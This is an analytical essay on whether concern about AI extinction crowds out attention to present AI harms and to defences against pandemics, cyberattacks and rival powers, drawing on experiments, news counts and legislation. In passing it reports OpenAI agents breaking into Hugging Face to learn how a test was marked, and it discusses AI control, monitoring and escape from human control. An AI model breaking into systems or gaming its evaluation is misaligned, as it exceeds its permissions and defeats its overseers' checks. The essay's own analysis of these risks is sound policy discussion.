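However much weight future people receive, a delay is justified only if it makes the launch safer. Bostrom assumes in his table of waiting times that safety improves by a fixed percentage each year, and Tokson assumes that regulation reduces the risk. Neither gives evidence of how much a particular pause or law would reduce the risk, which is what a government most needs to know before it decides to wait.

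## Whether fear of AI catastrophe hides present harms

A government that spends its time deciding when superintelligence would be safe to launch may do less for people whom AI systems already harm. Many critics of the AI safety movement think this is happening. They point to biased decisions about jobs and housing, poor pay for the workers who label training data, the copying of art and writing without consent, surveillance, and psychological damage to users. They also argue that talk of extinction suits AI companies, because the companies would rather face rules about a distant disaster than about the products they sell now.

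Talk of extinction could displace public concern about AI's present harms, news coverage of them, or laws and funding to address them. Evidence about its effect on one of these is weak evidence about its effect on the others.

### The claim in 2023 and 2026

The dispute became prominent in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The editors of *Nature* replied in an editorial that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific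 American* that the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and software that cheats workers of their wages. In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, made the most testable version of the claim when she said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones moves money and legislators' attention away from the existing ones.

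Tobias Osborne, a physicist in Hanover, revived the argument in January 2026. He told Business Insider that AI companies present themselves as guardians against catastrophe, so governments treat them "like national-security actors rather than product vendors" (*Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today, professor says*). He thinks this weakens their liability for ordinary harm, and he wants governments to apply existing product liability law to AI.

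In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The British magazine Prospect complained that reporters hardly questioned such warnings because they came from insiders. It quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that people who build regulations around "a future fantasy" give up on governing the technology that already exists. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes a related point about blame, that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks the press is overlooking a different problem, the general failure of American regulators.

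*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the chain of causes that these writers assume. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear. In another version, the talk makes technology executives more prominent in policy debates, where they argue for self-regulation. Such lobbying could well distract legislators, but governments would probably have consulted the heads of the largest AI companies anyway. The paper also points out that OpenAI's agreements with its staff restricted discussion of every kind of harm. A company that wanted to use extinction as a distraction would have had reason to let its staff discuss it.

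### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public opinion directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a few opening lines. Another group read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

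Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up a harm's probability with its severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the average rating.

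| What participants rated | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second experiment (3,000) | Third experiment (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 5-point scale (significant) | Not asked | +0.25 on a 5-point scale (significant); +0.31 on a 10-point scale |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18 on a 5-point scale (significant) | Not asked | +0.12 on a 5-point scale; +0.14 on a 10-point scale |
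| Likelihood of present harms | Not asked | +0.36 on a 10-point scale | +0.07 on a 10-point scale |
| Impact of present harms | Not asked | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | +0.11 on a 10-point scale |

"Significant" here means that the result passed the usual statistical test after a correction for testing 69 hypotheses. Without the correction, a few results would probably have passed by chance.

The headlines about extinction made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, while most ratings of present harms stayed level or rose slightly. The exception was the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a critic could fairly cite it as a sign of distraction. But the larger third experiment found a slight rise on the same question. Based on the P values Hoes and Gilardi report for that experiment,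 a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of its ten-point scales.

Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of the two kinds about equally. This doesn't mean they would put present harms first if they had to choose. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, notes that present harms are bound to seem more likely because they are already happening. But it is too confident in treating the results as proof that warnings of extinction clearly increase concern about present harms, since only the first experiment supports that claim so strongly.

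The experiments also have limits that matter to the wider argument. They measured opinions after people had read five headlines, which is a poor guide to the effect of months of such news. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that prints a story about extinction usually leaves out another story. Participants could rate every harm highly and did not have to divide a budget. They came from a panel of paid volunteers, which Hoes and Gilardi balanced for gender and ideology, and probably few were legislators or heads of foundations.

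Hoes's conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That is a fair reading, and it agrees with the research on the pandemic, in which worry about one danger rarely reduced worry about another. The distraction argument is probably wrong about what ordinary people worry about.

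### News coverage

Fear of catastrophe is more likely to displace present harms in the news, since a front page has limited space. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described harm from AI. They were published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the 2023 warnings of AI catastrophe. One article could mention several kinds of harm.

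| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 7 per cent of articles, and privacy and bias each appeared in nearly twice as many. The share mentioning existential risk was slightly higher in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent, and in right-leaning outlets. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction had displaced every other concern. Critics concerned mainly with data centres' use of energy and water have a stronger case, because existential risk got about four times as much coverage as environmental harm.

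The count is rough. Allaham and colleagues could not read about three-quarters of the articles they had selected, because of paywalls and dead links. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to sort the harms, and in a sample they also sorted by hand, it had put about 15 per cent of the harms in an irrelevant category. They also gave a front-page story the same weight as a short item on an inside page. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which uses different categories, found relatively little coverage of AI system safety and failures, but also little of privacy. So the low ranking of technical safety seems fairly robust, while the ranking of particular present harms depends on how researchers group them.

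The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, monitors news reports of harmful AI incidents, and its figures give some support to critics who say fear of AI catastrophe hides present harms. Reports of incidents seem to be getting more attention, but according to the OECD they have fallen as a share of all AI news. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the incidents into 14 themes and finds that some have gained coverage relative to others. These figures don't show what the press would have printed if nobody had warned of extinction.

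Company announcements are a more likely cause of the falling share than warnings of extinction. In 2018, well before the disputes over GPT-4, nearly 60 per cent of British news articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

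Google searches roughly show what readers looked up for themselves. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher in the months after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. In a simple statistical model that allows for general interest in AI, searches about extinction had little or no effect on searches for most critics and their organisations. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 of a standard deviation, searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3. Both falls are small but statistically distinguishable from zero, so there is some hint that interest in extinction displaced interest in these topics. But most people who search for "copyright" are not thinking about AI, and the model leaves out many other factors that could have affected both kinds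 of search.

Bender and other prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the alarm. This shows that people can gain an audience by opposing an argument about extinction, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone paid more attention to wage theft.

The press may give a false picture of what AI researchers think. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of nearly 4,000 researchers were more concerned about everyday problems in the use of AI than about apocalypse. Prospect complained that reporters miss this when they quote only the most alarmed insiders. But a researcher can name misuse as the main concern and still think there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

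Up to late 2024, extinction made up a modest share of the coverage, and the counts do not show that it displaced coverage of present harms. September 2026 may have been different. When a resignation and a call for a slowdown fill the news for two weeks, they very probably displace some other AI stories, but the counts end too early to show how many.

### Laws, money and institutions

The experiments do not cover legislators and funders, the people the critics most want to influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms less visible.

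The first large test of the distraction argument came in October 2023, within months of that year's warnings, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with dangerous models but also with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, has since said that he was wrong about distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports his view that campaigners on safety and campaigners on ethics have often benefited from each other's work, beginning with this order, although they are generally unwilling to cooperate. His change of mind carries some weight because he still criticizes the extinction argument. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

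Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the other combined democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that national governments and other international processes were already handling present harms. That division of labour is sensible only if those processes work.

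The same members of Congress have often sponsored bills on both catastrophic risks and present harms. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit frontier models to the Energy Department before releasing them. They also proposed to outlaw training AI on copyrighted work without permission and to bar minors from using AI companions. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) judged in April that the bill on companions was the most likely of the current bills to become law. Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which bans publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without the subject's consent. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* describes a patchwork of such narrow rules, each covering a particular technology and unconnected to the others. Congress has therefore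 done more about present harms than about extinction, but it has addressed them one at a time.

The bills that WLRN listed after Coxon's resignation mostly concerned dangerous or uncontrolled AI. Besides the Frontier Act and the proposed ban on superintelligence, they included an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. The list came from an article about doomsday warnings, so it probably overstates the share of bills that dealt with catastrophe. But the House had only one week left to act before its election break. With so little time, debating one bill deprives another of its chance, and critics could check that autumn's committee calendars for evidence that this happened.

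In other cases, opposition to regulation could explain weak protection against present harms more simply than fear of catastrophe does. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, but legislators later removed its ban on algorithmic discrimination, its duty of care and its impact assessments. MacCleery (2026), in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, blames more than 150 industry lobbyists. The White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to override state laws and protect developers from liability, and by her account it contained no privacy standard and no limits on surveillance. President Trump dismisses the warnings of extinction, so his administration's resistance to rules on present harms evidently did not depend on believing them.

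Britain provides the clearest case of a public body dropping a present harm. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study serious risks with security implications, such as help with weapons and cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Critics had feared that bias would be dropped in this way, but the government justified the change by citing national security and crime, not extinction. Fraud and child sexual abuse are also present harms.

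Evidence on funding is thinner and mostly goes against the claim. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on such harms. But foundations take months to settle a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the alarm about AI catastrophe. The figures also cover only a handful of organisations in one year, and the grants might have been larger without the alarm.

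Osborne's point about liability is separate, because a company could escape responsibility even if legislators were paying attention. In one counterexample, Google and Character.ai, which makes a role-playing chatbot, agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily and died by suicide. Talk of extinction did not protect them, though neither company had based its defence on a claim to be guarding against catastrophe. Anthropic's draft bill supports Osborne's point better, because a company that warns of catastrophe proposed a law that would cover only catastrophe and override some state laws. Officials who receive such a proposal have good reason to ask which existing rules it would remove.

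The claim that fear of AI catastrophe diverts attention from present harms remains unproven for laws and budgets. Governments have clearly neglected some present harms, but lobbying and hostility to regulation explain most of the American cases at least as well as fear of catastrophe does. The best support for the claim comes from agendas with room for only a few items, such as those of the British summit and the last week before an election break.

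### Common causes and the reverse claim

Some researchers deny that concern about AI catastrophe competes with concern about present harms. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, then philosophy fellows at the Center for AI Safety, wrote in The Boston Globe in July 2023 that both kinds of harm arise because companies have incentives to put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. They also conceded the critics' point that companies that said they wanted regulation had resisted proposals that would interfere with their business, such as limits on training data and redress for people whose data the companies had taken.

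*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, though sceptical about extinction, similarly argues that researchers can reduce existential risk while working on pressing, tangible problems, without anyone making extinction a global priority.

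Some remedies address both present harms and catastrophic risks, while others address only one. Product liability, which Osborne favours, could apply both to a chatbot that harms a child and to the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Outside audits and incident reports could also address both. But a rule that applies only above a certain amount of computing would miss a small program that screens job applicants unfairly, and giving applicants a right to appeal does nothing about biological weapons. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, therefore propose two laws, one on catastrophic risks from frontier models and one on harm to consumers. Even this combined plan would leave energy use and lost jobs for later.

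If attention is scarce, concern about present harms might equally crowd out concern about catastrophe. Despite its title, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes a similar claim. It argues that the Trump administration dislikes the word "safety" because it associates it with campaigns about bias, and that this makes officials less willing to hear about extinction. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is consistent with "safety" having become an awkward word, but neither case shows that officials would otherwise have done more to prevent catastrophe.

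Present harms have an advantage in persuading people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories about identifiable victims raised concern about AI more than stories about statistical ones, and a future catastrophe has no identifiable victims yet. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the European think tank CFG and two campaigning organisations, reports that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when people hear about harms close to them, such as lost jobs. Searches about extinction also fell back after spring 2023, while searches about present harms kept rising.

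All this suggests that present harms hold people's interest better, but it doesn't show that they reduce concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't report a test of whether they do, but one of their groups read only about present harms and then rated the existential ones. They have published the data, so another researcher could check whether that group became less worried about extinction.

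## Whether AI safety crowds out defence against other catastrophes

Some critics accept that governments should prepare for catastrophe, but say that work on AI safety takes effort away from defences against pandemics, cyberattacks, war and the concentration of power. Pandemics and wars have already killed many millions of people, so their danger is not speculative. This version of the diversion argument is the closest to Miller and Conko's original complaint, because it contrasts a speculative danger with graver or better-established ones.

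### Defences where the harm would occur

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this argument most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI mostly amplifies existing dangers, so the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the models, at the point where someone would do the harm.

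Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal a password. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. If its developer blocks such requests, honest users lose a useful tool, but allowing them helps thieves. Email filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about biological weapons. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online and controls on dangerous materials work whether or not attackers use AI. They would be glad if fear of AI led governments to fix old weaknesses, but they think that relabelling old risks as AI risks and prioritising AI-specific remedies would be "highly counterproductive".

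Phishing is an easy case, because filters are already good and a failure rarely causes more than financial loss. Defences against disease are slower, and a failure can kill thousands of people. The comparison with the internet also goes too far, because a model, unlike a web page, can answer a novice's questions and correct mistakes.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments might choose the wrong defence. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who suggested in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is abnormal enough to justify stopping companies from selling some products. Protecting schools, hospitals and power grids takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American government is bad at all of this. Restricting a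 few companies may take only an order from the president, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on the people who created the risk.

This explains crowding out more convincingly than the idea that people can only worry about so much. Officials who find resilience difficult may restrict an AI model instead and consider the problem solved. But this explanation also implies that they would have neglected resilience anyway, since concern about AI did not make the agencies bad at cooperating.

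Kapoor and Narayanan changed their position somewhat after hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was being marked. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want much more investment in "control", meaning ways to restrict and monitor AI agents that do not depend on the agents being well aligned, and they think extra money would do more good there than in alignment research. They also want defences against specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI.

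By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were asking for a different balance of defences that still included work on models. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* describes alignment as one part of a broad portfolio and calls resilience "the most neglected component today". Some researchers in AI governance had wanted both alignment and resilience for years. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk concentrate on what models can do and how developers release them, and argued that society should also improve its ability to adapt.

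### Extinction as the wrong standard

Two Breakthrough Journal writers who have spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic ones think AI safety is repeating the environmental movement's mistakes. They say fixation on misaligned machines has "diverted time and attention" from the more obvious danger that people will misuse AI. They also think the field should worry about catastrophe in general instead of using extinction as its standard.

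Their best example is a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By their account, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although it might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. RAND judged extinction more plausible if AI secretly produced enormous quantities of greenhouse gases. A government that set its priorities by whether a danger could cause extinction would put this far-fetched scenario above nuclear war, which is much more credible.

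The example is a good argument against using extinction as the only test. But RAND had set out to study extinction, and the two writers do not show that any government moved money or staff because of the result. Concern for future generations is also a reason to treat extinction as worse than a war with survivors, but it is no reason to ignore how likely each disaster is.

### Who neglected pandemics

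Pandemics are the strongest example of a neglected danger. In 2019 a report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries.

For eight billion people, that comes to $8 billion to $16 billion a year. If such a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of starting in any year, and preparation would prevent a tenth of the deaths, then preparation would save an average of 50,000 to 80,000 lives a year, at a cost of $100,000 to $320,000 each. At Broughel and Viscusi's value of $9.4 million for each death prevented, it would be well worth the money even if it saved only a tenth as many lives.

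This supports the third premise of the diversion argument, that the neglected danger is grave and fairly easy to reduce. But the timing is evidence against blaming AI safety for the neglect. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Much of this neglect came long before the risk of extinction from AI became a political subject in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves blame voters, who reward politicians more for disaster relief than for preparation.

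AI also takes up little of the public's political attention. In Gallup polls, about 0.5 per cent of people name AI or computer technology as the most important problem. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction barely changed people's concern about AI's present harms, which also suggests that AI safety does not crowd out other concerns much, although the experiments did not measure concern about pandemics.

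News coverage gives the critics slightly better evidence. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were a warning about cyberattacks, but received far less attention than Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction that September. However, the break-ins would probably have been a minor story anyway, because hacking is in the news every day and they did no known harm to ordinary people.

Many people who worry about AI also support work on pandemics. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money and effort do the most good, has promoted both, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with championing pandemic preparedness. A donor with a fixed budget still has to choose between the two. If these donors lost interest in AI, some of their money would probably go to biosecurity, but most governments and companies would have no particular reason to redirect theirs that way.

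### A biological attack with help from AI

Suppose someone with little training tries to use an AI model to make a biological weapon. Defenders can intervene at the model, at the companies that make DNA to order, and in the public health system.

| Defence | What it does | If the other two fail | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the model | The developer trains the model to refuse and blocks dangerous questions and answers | Fewer people get help, but nothing limits the harm done by those who succeed | Models without safeguards, and attackers who don't need AI |
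| At DNA suppliers | Suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences | It can still stop an order, whichever model the attacker used | Suppliers that don't check, and material from other sources |
| In public health | Officials detect the outbreak, distribute protective equipment, reduce airborne spread and speed up treatments | It can still limit how many people fall ill | The first victims |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company has had stronger safeguards on relevant models since May 2025, including programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. But as *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out, no rule obliges every developer to use safeguards, and people can cheaply remove them from some models, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

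Suppose that attacks would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year without any defence, and that three defences, including model safeguards, each remove 60 per cent of the harm that gets past the others. Together they leave 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 of the harm, or 6,400 deaths a year. If attackers obtain a model without safeguards, the other two defences still limit deaths to 16,000. A government that relied only on model safeguards, and made them stop 90 per cent of the harm, would expect 10,000 deaths a year while they worked and 100,000 if they failed.

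Three mediocre defences are therefore better than one good one. But the calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, and a model that helps an attacker past one might also help with the next. The true toll could then be higher than 16,000.

The example supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that downstream defences deserve more money. Masks and disease surveillance also save lives in natural pandemics, which safeguards on AI models cannot do. But the example does not support omitting those safeguards, which can stop some attacks before anyone has ordered DNA or fallen ill. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a plan from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers AI models, DNA suppliers, detection, response and attribution. Attribution means identifying who carried out an attack, and it may deter attackers who expect to be caught.

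Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) makes a reasonable case for AI companies sharing responsibility with hospitals and DNA suppliers, though these companies have an interest in doing so. The first half proposes duties for developers, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. The second calls for public investment to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". Anthropic notes that stockpiles, surveillance and hardened infrastructure take years to build, so a government that waits for the first attack will be too late.

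### When the AI system is the attacker

Hospitals can treat people after a biological attack, and engineers can repair software after a cyberattack, but neither would restore human control over an AI system that had permanently escaped it. This is the best reply to the claim that resilience could replace work on the models themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that well-defended networks would also obstruct a misaligned AI. They are right about systems like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which used methods human hackers have used for decades. Their argument is weaker for a system that can find new vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them, or persuade people to help it. In their 2025 essay, they called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that its true probability is zero. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*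 objects both to giving such risks low priority and to relying on control without alignment.

The objection about priority is sound, since an unproven risk can still deserve a great deal of effort. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example is an asteroid with a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. That risk was speculative in their sense until astronomers made more measurements, and it would have been foolish not to make them.

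Anthropic admits that its plans for resilience against loss of control are much less developed than those for biology and cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic suggests only that society should be able to detect and shut down AI systems that have gone out of control. A government therefore cannot yet choose resilience over work on models for this danger, because nobody has a detailed programme for it to fund.

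### Slowing down while China does not

The most influential version of the argument in Washington is that China might build the most capable AI first if safety rules slow American developers. Strictly speaking, this is a countervailing risk, not a diversion of attention from other risks.

The fear that an authoritarian government could take the lead in AI is reasonable. Amodei, who wants developers to slow down, compares a war between a country with advanced AI and one without it to Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. An authoritarian government with that advantage could threaten its neighbours and become very hard to challenge at home. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 for an international framework to slow development. The signatories acknowledged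 that no company could realistically slow down alone. President Trump has dismissed such calls as "negative forces", according to CNA.

Whether to slow AI development at home depends on how much doing so changes each risk and how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that slowing down lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points but raises the chance of domination by an authoritarian rival by 20 points. The slowdown is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than four times as bad as the domination. If an agreement reduced that 20-point increase to 2 points, the slowdown would be worthwhile even if domination were twice as bad as the catastrophe.

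Even without an agreement, slowing American AI companies may reduce the United States' lead over China less than it first appears. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this would also slow Chinese companies, which learn from American models' answers and could steal better models and methods if American companies had them. If a six-month delay in the United States set China back by three months, the United States would lose only three months of its lead. The US government could also relax its limits if China sped up, or tighten them if China adopted similar ones. This argument weakens as Chinese companies rely more on their own research.

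Amodei also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and a coalition of democracies that shares supply chains. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions of this kind can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading for a few months at most. A few months would be useful if American developers spent them on safety. But if China did not slow down at all, a six-month lead would cover only two of the 90-day waiting periods Amodei proposes for new models, and each further wait would put the United States behind.

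Agreement with China would remove this limit, but the two governments have made little progress. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

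None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI. They do give officials a place to negotiate a limit, and an incident channel might reduce the chance of a war over a misunderstood cyberattack. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) argues that China also has to become properly frightened of AI. If Chinese leaders see the danger as an American problem, they have little reason to accept a limit that requires them to give something up.

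Resilience measures largely avoid the difficulty. American DNA suppliers can screen their orders without giving China any advantage in AI. Screening also works against an attacker who uses a Chinese model, whereas a rule that covers only American developers does not.

### When the two kinds of defence compete

The sharpest disagreement is over who should have powerful models. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI and wants many organisations to have capable models, partly so that defenders can use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open models and more competition, but they concede that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. Naam says he would reconsider if he believed a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

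Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models cautiously while preparing to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Option value is therefore a reason to delay releasing the most capable models while defenders learn what those models can do. The case for wide access is much stronger for weaker models, whose dangers researchers understand better.

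The two kinds of defence also compete for infectious disease specialists, who could test models or improve disease surveillance. Once one defence works well, improving another saves fewer lives. In the example of the biological attack, raising the model safeguards from 60 to 80 per cent would save 20,000 lives a year if there were no other defences, but only 3,200 if the other two were in place. A government with good public health defences can therefore reasonably spend less on model safeguards, at least against biological attacks.

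Each kind of defence can also make the other more useful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, a three-month delay lets engineers use it to repair hospital systems before criminals have it, but the delay achieves little if nobody makes the repairs. Three months is also far too short to build a national disease surveillance system, so that work has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model.

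Congress could easily regulate AI models without funding wider resilience measures. The reported provisions of Anthropic's October draft bill cover the testing and suspension of models, and none funds the resilience measures in the company's own framework. Requiring developers to test their models costs the government fairly little, whereas protective equipment, disease surveillance and repairs to hospital software need public money every year.
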